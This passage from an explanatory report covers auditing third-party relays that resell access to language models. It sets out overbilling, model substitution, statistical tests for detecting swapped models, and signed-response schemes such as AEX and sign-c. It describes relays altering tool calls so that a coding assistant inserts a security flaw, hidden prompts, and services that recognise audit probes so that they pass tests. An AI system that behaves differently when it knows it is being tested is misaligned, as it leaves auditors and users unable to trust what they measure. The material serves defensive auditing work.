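194 × $1.50/million + 4,224 × $0.15/million ≈ $0.00092

At the same prices, 36 tokens would have cost about $0.00005, so the customer paid 17 times as much for the input. A low price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a low price per question. The amounts are tiny for one question, but a business may send millions.

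Over the whole second round, R11's reported tokens came to $1.20107 at the listed prices, and the account balance fell by $1.2011. A customer who checked the bill against the usage report would have found nothing wrong.

Two explanations fit these figures. R11 may have added a long set of instructions to every request, which the model read and R11 charged for at cost, or it may have forwarded the 36 tokens unchanged and reported a larger number.

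| | R11 added text | R11 inflated the count |
|---|---|---|
| Input the model read | 4,418 tokens | 36 tokens |
| Input R11 reported | 4,418 tokens | 4,418 tokens |
| Charge for the input | $0.00092 | $0.00092 |
| Bill matches reported usage | Yes | Yes |

Only the row the customer can't see differs. The large cached portion is some evidence of added text, because a provider can reuse a passage that arrives in identical form each time, though R11 writes the cached figure too.

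The accuracy results are also inconclusive. Five relays reported surpluses of more than 4,000 tokens, and the test flagged all five for accuracy in both rounds, as one might expect if added instructions were changing the answers. But in the second round, one of them reported a surplus of 4,216 cached tokens for GPT-6 Astra, even though its accuracy with that model was almost the same as the official API's. Three relays reported up to 355 fewer tokens than the official API for some requests, so relays' counts can be lower than the official ones as well as higher.

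The explanation matters to the auditor as well as the customer. If R11 added text, every test through it measured the model's response to a request that differed from the one the auditor wrote. If R11 only inflated the count, it overcharged the customer but did not affect the test results. A token count sent directly from the provider to the customer would help determine which happened.

Some billing errors are easier to catch because customers can check the charges against a relay's own prices and usage reports. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-4o at ten relays and found that two had overcharged, by 7.6% and 62.8%. At the other eight, the charges matched the reported usage, but this does not confirm that the reported usage was accurate.

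### Research done through relays

The 187 papers may be only part of the problem, because Zhang and colleagues could search only public code. But an address in a paper's code does not prove that every result came through that service. The researchers published no names and did not accuse anyone of misconduct, since few people knew of the risk when most of the papers were written.

The damage depends on what a paper claims. Suppose a paper tests GPT-5 through relay A or E and reports that a new method beats it by five points on competition mathematics. Both relays scored between 2 and 8 points below the official GPT-5 on such a test, so the whole lead might come from the relay. A comparison of two ways of wording a question through the same relay is more reliable, provided that both sets of requests reached the same model. Even then, it isn't safe to say which model the result describes.

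A relay can distort safety research by making a model look safer, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash, or by making it look disobedient when the relay returns tool calls that the researcher had disabled. A provider could fairly reply that the study had not tested its product.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the official API wherever possible, if necessary through a co-author in a country where the provider sells access. Researchers who must use a relay should publish its address, the advertised model, the dates and the price. They should test the relay before and during the work, because one relay in the November study matched the official model in one test and fell 25 points behind it less than three weeks later. They should also publish the raw responses so that others can recheck them, although these would preserve only what the relay delivered.

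This also applies to reputable relays such as OpenRouter. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed that they used it in their study of delusional conversations, so readers can take that into account.

### Several relays in a row

A relay may buy its access from another relay. Crosley repeats an example from the April paper in which a developer buys from a reseller on Taobao, who gets access from a larger reseller, who uses OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company running the model. The developer chose only the Taobao reseller and can't see the others. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, any intermediary in the chain can change a tool call without the others detecting it.

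Such chains form easily. When the researchers set up weakly protected relays as decoys, other operators began sending customers' traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 coding sessions from 398 projects or machines, and exposed 99 credentials. Customers who had chosen only the first relay could not have known that their work was passing through a research experiment.

Because relays can buy from other relays, it is harder to assign blame even when the misbehaviour is certain. If somebody uses a planted credential after it passes through relay X, the culprit could be X or any operator that X buys from, and X may truthfully say that it passed everything on unchanged. The researchers had the same problem when they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key. They could see strangers using it, but could not always tell whether a relay operator, someone further along a chain or an unrelated person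 was responsible.

Researchers who control the whole path can find the cause by changing one part at a time. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *KeyPooling* to find where relays stop keeping their customers' stored data separate. They found that a later relay could undo a protection applied by an earlier one. None of the five open-source gateways they tested gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. The provider may therefore see many customers as one account and be unable to identify the auditor's requests in its records without the relay's help.

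An outside auditor can sometimes tell when relays share a supplier. In the November study, three relays, including R11, reported almost the same total for the question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, and each reported exactly 4,224 cached tokens. In the March audit, the three relays' Gemini answers agreed with the official ones on between 49.57% and 49.65% of medical questions. Such close matches suggest a common supplier or common software, though neither study could confirm it. If the relays do share a supplier, an auditor who reports three faulty relays has found the same fault three times, and a customer who switches from one to another will still be affected by it.

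## Detecting changes by testing from outside

An auditor who suspects a relay can test it without the cooperation of anyone on the path. The auditor sends the same requests to the relay and to a trusted source of the advertised model, called the reference, and compares the answers. The reference may be the provider's official API or, for an open-weight model, a copy on the auditor's own computer.

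Comparing a service's answers word for word with those from a reference copy of the model would flag honest services. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to commercial services hosting two open models and to their own copies of those models, with randomness switched off. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the copies, probably because hardware and software differ from one host to another. Asking a model what it is didn't help much either. The answers gave the right family and developer, but details such as the model's size were correct less than 5% of the time.

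Auditors therefore compare patterns across many answers and test whether chance could explain any difference. The test's significance level, which auditors usually set at 5%, is the chance of flagging a service that matches the reference. Its power is the chance of flagging a service that differs.

### Knowledge probes

A knowledge probe is a question about an obscure fact that the advertised model remembers and other models probably don't. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, build and use such probes in five steps:

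1. Ask the reference to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, and turn each into a question.
2. Ask the reference each question again under slightly different settings, and keep the questions that it always answers the same way.
3. Ask the remaining questions once more, and record how often the reference disagrees with its own earlier answers.
4. Ask the suspect service the same questions, and count the answers that differ from the stored ones.
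5. Calculate how likely that count would be if the service disagreed with the stored answers no more often than the reference does.

A wrong answer from the official model is as useful for detecting changes as a right one, provided the model repeats it. If the model always gives the same wrong length for a minor river, a service that gives a different length, even the correct one, counts as a mismatch.

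The auditor counts the mismatches, *k*, among *n* usable answers, takes a cautious upper estimate of the reference's own mismatch rate, and calculates the probability of *k* or more mismatches at that rate. If the probability is below 5%, the test flags the service. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's answers failed to match its stored answers 4.3% of the time over 681 questions. One relay selling that model also had 4.3% mismatches and passed. Another had 19.7% and failed, and a third was close to the threshold at 8.2%.

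The questions must be neither too easy nor too hard. In a comparison of four models, the reference model repeated its own answers to well-chosen questions 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. The other models agreed with the reference model too often on common facts for those questions to be useful. The reference model repeated its own answers less than half the time on extremely obscure facts.

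The auditor needs only ordinary access to both services. Across 16 models, the test detected all 155 swaps for a cheaper or similarly priced model and flagged none of the 16 honest services. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of building the questions. Wu and colleagues adapted the method for their study of 20 relays and scored correct answers instead of matches.

### How many probes an audit needs

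A relay that replaces only some of its answers is much harder to catch. Suppose the official model answers 90% of the probes correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 40%. If the relay sends 20% of its traffic to the substitute, its expected score is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Let *u* be the official score and *v* the relay's. The number of probes the auditor must send to each side is approximately

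*n* = 7.84 × [*u*(1 − *u*) + *v*(1 − *v*)] / (*u* − *v*)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the two scores vary by chance. With 20% of the traffic replaced, *n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 probes per side.

| Share of traffic replaced | Relay's expected score | Probes needed per side |
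|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 40 |
| 20% | 80% | 200 |
| 5% | 87.5% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 89.5% | 58,000 |

The number of probes needed rises steeply as the scores get closer, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between them. Cutting the replaced share from 20% to 5% multiplies that number by about 13. A better substitute is also harder to detect. If it answered 80% of the probes correctly instead of 40%, a relay that replaced 20% of its traffic would score 88%, and the auditor would need about 3,800 probes per side instead of 200.

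An auditor who already knows the official score precisely from a large stored set of answers needs fewer probes. About 85 probes to the relay would detect 20% replacement, and about 1,200 would detect 5%.

Fang and colleagues spent $0.24 to put their 681 questions to Claude Opus 4.6, so 58,000 questions would cost about $20 at the same rate. Finding enough usable questions is harder, and they ended up with only 105 to 681 per model. An auditor can repeat questions, but a customer who asks the same obscure question hundreds of times looks unusual. The service may also change during a long test.

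The formula assumes that each answer is an independent observation. Fang and colleagues put up to ten questions in one request, and a relay would send all of them to the same model, so the answers give the auditor less information than answers to ten separate requests would. In simulations of this setup, two rounds of testing reached 95% power only when the relay replaced at least 15% to 34% of requests with a budget model, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes of a similar class, the minimum was 22% to 55%.

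Auditing many services also raises the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 honest relays at the 5% level, the chance of flagging at least one is 64%. Retesting helps, but relays can change between tests. In the study by Wu and colleagues, several gained or lost a flag between rounds.

### Comparing whole answers

Knowledge probes can miss changes that leave a model's memory intact but affect how it writes. Model equality testing compares the text itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same 25 or so prompts to the reference and the service and collect about ten answers to each prompt from both. They measure the overlap between two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both texts have the same character. The statistic is

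*D* = overlap within the reference's answers + overlap within the service's answers − 2 × overlap between the two sets

where each overlap is an average over pairs of answers. Statisticians call it the maximum mean discrepancy. If two reference answers share 30 characters on average, two service answers share 34, and a reference answer and a service answer share 29, then *D* = 30 + 34 − 58 = 6. If both came from the same model, *D* would be close to zero.

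To decide whether a *D* of 6 is large, the auditor pools all the answers, then splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. The test flags the service if the real *D* is larger than 95% of the recalculated values.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of open models, such as compressed copies that store the model's numbers less precisely. When Gao and colleagues applied it in summer 2024 to 31 services hosting Meta's Llama models, 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. The test needs only text, so it also works for closed models if the official API serves as the reference. It detects partial substitution poorly. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of the answers from a compressed copy of the same model, the test's power fell to about 5%, the rate at which it would flag an unaltered model by chance.

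The rank-based uniformity test uses more information about the reference and fewer requests to the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the service and generate 100 answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model. The auditor then scores all 101 answers. Each token has a rank, which is its position in the local model's list of likely next tokens, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A high score means that the answer contains words the model rarely produces.

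The auditor next works out what fraction of the 100 local answers score lower than the service's answer. If the service runs the same model, the fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and across many prompts the fractions spread out evenly. If a different model wrote some of the answers, they tend to bunch up near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the unevenness:

*W* = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *w*<sub>*i*</sub>]²

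Here *n* is the number of prompts and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th smallest fraction. The bracket compares each fraction with the value it would have if the fractions were evenly spaced.

Zhu and colleagues' test generally detected more substitutions than model equality testing when each used 100 requests to the service. Neither test could reliably detect an 8-bit compressed copy of two of the three models tried. The larger restriction is that the auditor needs token probabilities from a local copy of the model, so Zhu's test can't check a relay selling Claude or GPT-6.

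### Fingerprints from simple choices

When asked to pick a number at random, a language model tends to favour certain numbers, which vary from model to model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) uses these tendencies to identify models. Five prompts ask the model to choose from short lists, such as letters, numbers or colours. The auditor sends each prompt to the relay 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored reference answers per prompt.

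For each prompt, the auditor calculates a chi-squared statistic, the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over all the choices. The expected counts are those the two services would produce if they had the same habits. This gives a probability *p*<sub>*j*</sub> for each prompt, and a small one means that chance is a poor explanation. The auditor then combines the probabilities from all *J* prompts:

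*K* = (1/*J*) Σ tan[π(0.5 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)]  and  overall probability = 0.5 − arctan(*K*)/π

The method, called the Cauchy combination test, preserves strong evidence from one prompt even when the other results are weak. If one of five prompts gives a probability of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, *K* is about 64 and the overall probability is 0.005, low enough to flag the relay. Averaging the five probabilities would give 0.4.

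An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models the researchers priced. For those models, the test reached the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time when the relay used one model throughout. An auditor who also stores fingerprints of possible substitutes can use the same data to estimate which one the relay used and for what share of requests. In simulations with an even mix of two models, the estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points, or less than two with 500 answers per prompt. The method assumes that the real substitute is among the candidates and that the relay treats all requests alike.

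Some services for AI agents return only tool calls, which leaves little or no text to compare. For these services, *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the choice of tool as the fingerprint. It gives the model a neutral task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several calendar tools that would do the job equally well, listed in random order. It runs 20 such tasks 50 times each on both the reference and the service. The test statistic is the sum of squared differences between how often the reference and the service chose each tool. Shuffling the answers between the two, as in model equality testing, shows how large a sum chance would produce.

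The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and never flagged a model compared with itself. It also flagged no differences when the researchers compared nine OpenAI models accessed through OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API.

| Test | Statistic | Reference the auditor needs | Requests to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probes | Number of mismatches with stored answers | Answers from the official API or a local copy | 105 to 681 questions, up to ten per request |
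| Model equality testing | Difference in average overlap (*D*) | Text from the official API or a local copy | About 250 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Unevenness of ranks (*W*) | Local copy with token probabilities | 100 |
| Distributional fingerprints | Chi-squared per prompt, then combined | Answers from the official API or a local copy | 250 |
| AgentProv | Squared differences in tool choice | Tool calls from the official API or a local copy | 1,000 |

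### Honest services that fail

A relay can serve exactly the advertised model and still fail a test for model substitution because it adds a hidden system prompt to each request. Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the answers of five small open models with and without an added system prompt. Each comparison used the same model on both sides, so every substitution the test reported was a false positive.

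| Hidden prompt | Model equality testing | Rank-based uniformity test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions of about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

A short instruction changes a model's wording more easily than it changes which calendar tool the model picks. AgentProv's one mistake involved a very small model whose tool calls changed format under the long prompt. With only fifteen trials, AgentProv's true false-alarm rate could be above 30%, but the gap between it and the two text tests is too large to dismiss.

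Hidden text seems to be common. Of 75 OpenRouter services, 44% reported a different number of input tokens than the model's official format should produce. Suppose an auditor tests 100 relays, of which ten substitute models, 40 use the advertised model but add a hidden prompt, and 50 change nothing. Suppose too that every test catches all ten substitutes and flags 5% of the 50 unchanged relays, or about three. Model equality testing would also flag about 27 of the 40 relays with hidden prompts, so only ten of its roughly 40 flags would be correct. AgentProv would flag about three of those 40 relays, so ten of its roughly 16 flags would be correct.

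Even a formatting difference can trigger a flag. Zhu and colleagues found that model equality testing flagged one host's copy of Mistral every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. When they put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

Changed settings alone can also cause rejection. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered its instructions or settings in 26 ways. Small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, led their test to flag Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. Telling DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in a structured format led to a flag almost every time. Knowledge probes held up better when Fang and colleagues compared five models with themselves under six combinations of instructions and settings. Their own test flagged none of the 30 cases, while model equality testing flagged 29. Researchers who propose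 a test tend to choose conditions that suit it, so these comparisons probably favor the newer method in each case. There is stronger evidence that model equality testing is sensitive to prompts and settings, because two separate teams found this.

A test that flags an honest relay may still be useful, because a customer who pays for plain access to a model may reasonably object to a hidden prompt.

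Running several tests can help narrow down the cause. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested nine OpenRouter services, five of which reported extra input tokens. Model equality testing, which compares text, flagged all five. AgentProv, which compares tool choices, flagged only the one with the most extra tokens. A service that reports extra tokens and fails the text test but passes the tool-choice test probably adds a prompt. Another service, selling Mistral-Nemo, reported no extra tokens but failed both tests and the rank-based test, which makes a changed model more likely. Nobody outside those services could confirm either explanation.

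### Allowing for honest differences

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reduces false alarms by separating changes that affect every answer from changes that affect only some. A hidden setting usually shifts all of a service's answers slightly in the same direction, while a relay that replaces 10% of its answers adds a few odd ones and leaves the rest unchanged.

The auditor collects one answer to each of 200 prompts and runs every answer through a local copy of the advertised model. The score of an answer is

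(how surprising the answer is to the model − how surprising the model's answers normally are) / standard deviation

The auditor then adjusts the local model's temperature, the setting for randomness, until the scores average about zero, which cancels most of any shift common to all the answers. The test statistic is the number of answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers under 16 to 19 honest set-ups with different temperatures, repetition penalties, compression levels and a default system prompt. The threshold comes from the set-up that produces the most answers scoring above 3, and in these experiments it was between five and eight out of 200.

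Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that appeared honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. With 10% of answers replaced, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. With 5% replaced, power ranged from zero to 96%, depending mostly on the substitute. They also recalibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test to accept the same honest set-ups. At 200 requests, neither could then detect any of the 10% replacements.

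The method is a clear advance for open-weight models but can't check closed ones. It also still raises some false alarms. It flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

AgentProv makes the opposite trade-off. It rarely reacts to hidden prompts but often misses partial substitution. In a mix of GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini, it detected the substitution when the mini model answered 60% of requests but not when it answered 50%. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, it missed the substitution even at 60%.

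### When a service recognises a test

All of these tests depend on the service treating the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could recognise familiar test questions and use the genuine model only for those. The auditor would then learn how the service behaves during tests, but not how it treats other customers.

A relay also weakens a test if it recognises only some of the probes. Suppose it replaces 20% of ordinary answers but recognises half the probes and leaves those answers alone. The substitute then answers only 10% of the probes. In the worked example, the relay's score would rise from 80% to 85%, and the auditor would need about 680 probes per side instead of 200. If the relay recognised every probe, no number of probes would be enough.

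Newer tests are harder to recognize. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary messages from real users and send each one once. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions for each audit and have another model rewrite them as natural requests. In their experiments, four formats caught every substitution without a false alarm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks secret and scoring them separately. They trained a small model to copy a larger one's tool choices on 48 tasks, and it passed on those tasks but failed on 12 it had not seen. If a service passes on published tasks but fails on secret ones, an auditor has good reason to suspect that it treats the published tasks specially.

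Secret tasks work only while they stay secret, and even then a relay could identify an auditor by their account or behaviour. Miao and colleagues leave the problem of relays that recognise test requests to future work. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider who knows exactly how it works.

### Changed answers that look normal

A substitute may also write much like the advertised model. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, the hardest substitute to detect was an earlier release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. When the earlier release came from its developer's own platform and wrote longer answers, power never exceeded 7%, even with 25% of the answers replaced and 400 requests. Most of its answers were presumably ones the newer model might have written. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect.

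Rewriting a single answer is even harder to notice. *DiFR* (2025) explains that model equality testing and the rank-based test check whether outputs are consistent with what a model would usually write, not whether the model produced a particular answer. If a relay changes one digit of the claim number in the farm insurer's tool call, the altered number is as plausible as the original, and one character in several hundred hardly affects the average overlap. Sending more requests doesn't help, because the auditor has no copy of the original answer for comparison.

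The program that receives the answer can catch some of these changes without statistics. For example, the insurer's software could check the claim number in the tool call against the farmer's letter. That check would find the error, but it wouldn't show whether a relay changed the number or the model got it wrong.

### Which audit questions these tests can answer

Outside tests are most useful for finding out whether customers receive what the official service would have sent. If a test finds a difference, and a second test with new reference answers finds it again, that is good evidence that customers are receiving something else. This evidence covers only requests like the auditor's, made during the test period. If a test finds no difference, there may be none, it may be too small for the test to detect, or the tested service may have hidden it.

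The tests cannot show what the model generated in response to a particular request. With a closed model, even the reference answers come through the provider's service. If the provider rewrites certain answers for every customer, the relay's answers will match the official ones because both contain the same rewriting. A local copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem, but it shows how the model responds to the auditor's request, which may differ from the request the service passed on.

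The tests also can't identify who made a change, though an auditor with separate access to parts of the path can narrow the search. If the insurer's relay matches the reference when the auditor calls it directly but not when the auditor goes through the insurer's gateway, the gateway is the likely cause. A relay's own suppliers are harder to test this way because the relay's customers usually can't call them directly.

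## Signed responses and receipts for permitted changes

Statistical tests can show that a relay's answers differ from the official ones on average, but not whether anyone altered a particular answer. To check a single answer, the customer needs a signature from the company that produced it.

To sign a text, the provider first hashes it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, a standard hash function. The provider then makes the signature by combining the hash with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but making a new one requires the private key. If somebody alters the text on the way, its hash no longer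 matches the one the provider signed.

### Why signing the whole message fails

If the provider signed every byte of its response, the signature would fail even if the insurer's gateway only swapped the order of two fields in a tool call, such as the tool's name and the claim number. The claims system would file the same claim either way, but the two versions have different hashes. The signature would also fail if the gateway masked a name or buffered a streamed answer (collected the pieces and sent them on together).

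In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried signing different parts of a response. A signature over the raw bytes failed if a relay reordered even one field, and a signature that covered the prose failed whenever a relay reformatted it. Users soon learn to ignore a check that fails on traffic from honest relays, which makes the check useless.

AEX, which Guan proposed in March 2026, puts the fields of a response in a fixed order and standardises spacing and numbers before hashing, so a gateway can rearrange the response without breaking the signature. This doesn't work for masking, which changes the words, so AEX has each party that changes an answer sign a receipt for the change.

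### The records AEX produces

AEX adds a block of signed records to an ordinary API response and leaves the rest unchanged. The records contain commitments, which are hashes that tie a record to an exact text without revealing it.

The request commitment is a hash of what the user's software sent. The user can have it cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, the hash also covers the absence of a listed field, so a user who lists "tools" but sends none will see a mismatch if a relay adds some. A trusted gateway that changes the request on purpose signs a receipt with hashes of the request before and after the change, and the final record then also includes a commitment to the changed request, *q′*.

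The output commitment depends on how the answer travels. If the provider sends the answer whole, it is a hash of the entire response, including details such as the token count. If the provider streams the answer, AEX links the pieces in a chain. Let *h* be the hash function, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> the *i*-th piece, *a* the request commitment and *e* the commitment to *q′*, which equals *a* if nobody changed the request. Leaving out some fixed labels, the chain is

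*g*<sub>0</sub> = *h*(*a*, *e*)  and  *g*<sub>*i*</sub> = *h*(*g*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *h*(*i*, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>))

After *n* pieces, the output commitment is *g*<sub>*n*</sub>. Each value depends on everything before it, so a relay that drops, inserts, swaps or alters a piece changes the final value. The provider can also sign a checkpoint partway through, so that a user whose connection fails can confirm the text received so far.

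Even a gateway that only regroups the pieces of a streamed answer changes the chain and needs a receipt. AEX does not allow checkpoints on a stream that a gateway has changed, because the provider's checkpoints cover the original pieces, not the ones the user receives. The user therefore cannot check any of the answer until it ends, and someone may have acted on it by then.

These commitments could have shown why R11, a relay, reported 4,418 input tokens where the official API reported 36. If R11 had added text, the provider would have signed a commitment to a different request from the customer's. If R11 had inflated the count, the response would no longer have matched the provider's signature. Both checks work only if the provider signs and the customer's software requires that signature.

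### A masked name and phone number

Suppose a user asks how to reach a specialist, and the provider answers "Call Dr Lopez on 555-0142". The user's company masks personal data at its gateway, so the user receives "Call Dr {NAME} on {PHONE}". Let *A* be the hash of the original response and *B* the hash of the masked one. AEX produces three records.

| Record | Signed by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
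| Receipt for the original output | Provider | *A*, with the commitment to the request |
| Receipt for the change | Gateway | *A* became *B*, with a label such as "mask personal data" |
| Final attestation | Gateway | The request commitment, *B* and both receipts |

The user's software checks them as follows:

1. It hashes the request it sent and compares the result with the request commitment.
2. It hashes the response it received and compares the result with *B*.
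3. It checks every signature, and that the user trusts both signers.
4. It checks that the receipt for the change starts at *A* and ends at *B*.

If everything matches, the user knows that the provider signed some answer to this request and that the gateway takes responsibility for turning that answer into the delivered text. The user can't recalculate *A* without the original, so they have to trust the gateway about what changed. If the provider had written "Do not call Dr Lopez on 555-0142" and the gateway had deleted the first two words as well as masking the rest, every check would still have passed.

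An auditor with a sealed, encrypted copy of the original can also decrypt it, hash it and compare the result with *A*. If they match, the copy is genuine, even if the gateway's operator kept it, because a doctored copy would have a different hash. The auditor can then compare the two versions to see whether the gateway masked only the name and number. If it also deleted "Do not", its signature is evidence of the change that the operator can't plausibly deny. Someone has to keep the originals, though, because a hash can't restore a lost copy.

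If the gateway omits the receipt, the result depends on what it sends instead.

| Sent with the masked text | Result of the user's check | What an auditor with the original can show |
|---|---|---|
| All three records | Verified | The gateway made this exact change |
| Only the provider's signature on the original | Tampered | Someone changed the text after the provider signed it |
| Only the gateway's signature on the masked text | Verified, if the user trusts the gateway | The gateway delivered this text, but nothing proves that the copy is the original |
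| No signature | Not attested | The two texts differ, but nothing proves that the copy is the original |

In the second row, the user's software can't distinguish harmless masking from a malicious rewrite. The case in the third row is more dangerous because the check succeeds. AEX checks the provider's receipt only if one is present, so the user's own rules have to require it. A company that buys its gateway from a supplier could also require receipts in the contract.

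Receipts are most useful when an answer passes through several intermediaries. Suppose a relay changes the claim number in the insurer's tool call and signs nothing, and the insurer's gateway then masks the farmer's name. Before signing its own receipt, the gateway has to check the ones it received, and it finds that the tool call doesn't match the provider's signed hash. The change must therefore have happened between the provider and the gateway. Without the provider's signature, the insurer would need the relay's own records to trace the error. If the relay buys from another relay, the insurer still can't tell which of them was responsible.

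AEX exists only as a prototype. Guan tested it on one computer, with a simulated provider in place of a real model. All 100 timed runs passed the checks, which took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the set-up. This shows that the design works and takes little computing time, but not that it would work with the variety of real gateways.

### Guessing the original from its hash

A bare hash gives the masked data in the example almost no protection, because the original text is so short. The user has *A* from the provider's receipt and can see the form of the original from the masked text, so they can fill in names and numbers, hash each guess and compare it with *A*. With 100,000 surnames and 10 million seven-digit phone numbers, there are a trillion combinations, which a graphics card trying five billion hashes a second would get through in a little over three minutes. The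 hash also covers the other fields of the response, but the user has already received most of those.

The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the text before hashing. The user would then have to guess this value too, which is infeasible at 128 bits. The provider or gateway keeps the value with the sealed original, and the auditor uses both to recalculate *A*.

AEX includes a random value, called a nonce, but it doesn't solve this problem. The user's software chooses the nonce, so it can't hide anything from the user. The software adds it to the request commitment, which makes repeated requests harder to link and can help the software detect when a relay resends an old signed answer. The nonce enters the chain of a streamed answer through that commitment, but it never enters the hash of an answer sent whole. The provider could instead put its own random value in the response as an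 extra field, and the gateway could remove that field along with the name and number.

Guan notes that receipts can also reveal that a hidden original existed, which intermediaries handled it and which policy they applied. A company that keeps its filter policies confidential therefore has a reason not to publish receipts.

### Signing only what triggers an action

In May 2026, Luo and colleagues published a narrower scheme, sign-c, in which the provider signs only the tool calls. They reason that this is enough because software acts on tool calls, not on the text around them. They had already shown that a relay can rewrite one field of a tool call so that a coding assistant adds a security flaw while the visible tests still pass. Email has used a similar method for years, with the sending domain signing selected parts of a message so that mail servers along the way can handle it without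 breaking the signature.

In sign-c, a component at the provider extracts the tool calls, in order, with their names and contents, and the reason the model stopped. It puts them in a standard form and signs a record:

signed record = (session, turn, *h*(request), *h*(tool calls and stop reason))

The session and turn numbers prevent a relay from reusing an old signed tool call. A small program on the user's computer recalculates the record and passes the tool call to the assistant only if the result matches. The program also signs outgoing requests so the provider can detect whether a relay has rewritten them. It can encrypt the body of each message and leave the fields the relay needs for routing readable.

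A dishonest relay might delete the signature and let the user assume that the provider doesn't sign. To prevent this, the program comes with a list of the providers that sign and their public keys. If an answer from one of them arrives unsigned, the program rejects it. The relay can still refuse to forward messages, but the user would notice. This protection fails if the relay's operator also supplies the program, since the operator could change the list.

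The researchers ran sign-c on the relay software new-api, where it rejected all the altered answers they replayed, 353 from programming exercises and 58 from real bug fixes. Any sound signature should do that, so the number of false alarms is more informative. It raised none on the unaltered versions of those answers or on 694 unaltered responses from a general test of AI agents. Zero out of 694 is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.4%, which would matter to an assistant that makes hundreds of tool calls a day.

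The tests covered reordered fields and altered spacing, but relays also routinely reassemble streams and convert between providers' formats. The tests did not cover those changes, so false alarms may be more common in ordinary use.

The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the median call time of 17.8 seconds. Signing at the provider took about two-thirds of the added time.

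AEX and sign-c would treat the same changes quite differently.

| Event | AEX | sign-c |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway reorders the fields | Passes | Passes |
| A gateway masks a name in a letter | Passes only with a receipt | Passes, because the letter is unsigned |
| A gateway masks a name in a tool call | Passes only with a receipt | Fails |
| A relay changes a phone number in a letter | Fails | Passes |
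| A relay changes the claim number in a tool call | Fails | Fails |
| The signature is missing | Reported as not attested, and the user's rules decide what happens next | Fails, if the provider is on the list |

For the farm insurer, sign-c would protect the instruction that files the claim but not the letter the farmer reads. "Call Dr Lopez on 555-0142" would have no protection unless it appeared in a tool call. Some agents also run code that the model writes in the body of its answer, and sign-c would not protect them unless it covered that code too. An auditor studying what people read therefore needs something like AEX, while a developer who mainly fears a hijacked coding assistant may prefer sign-c, which needs no cooperation from the gateway.

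### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature doesn't show that an answer is true. If the model invents Dr Lopez's phone number, the provider will sign the invented number.

AEX can expose an undeclared instruction that a relay adds to the request, but it doesn't rule out a hidden prompt. If the provider adds its own instructions after the request arrives, the request commitment can still match, and nothing obliges the provider to disclose the addition. When a gateway signs a receipt for a changed request, the user learns that the request changed but not necessarily what the new instructions are.

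A signature also doesn't prove that the named model ran. The signed response usually includes a model's name, which puts the provider's claim on record and could matter in a dispute, but the claim may be wrong. Under Anthropic's silent limit on Claude Fable 5, for example, signed answers would have passed every check. To show which model ran, the provider would need stronger evidence, such as proof from the hardware or from the computation itself.

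A receipt also does not show that a permitted change was reasonable. When Hu and colleagues had a small model rewrite flagged answers, some rewrites lost details of crisis hotlines. A gateway that did the same could sign a valid receipt labelled "safety rewrite" for each one, and nobody could judge the change without reading the original answer.

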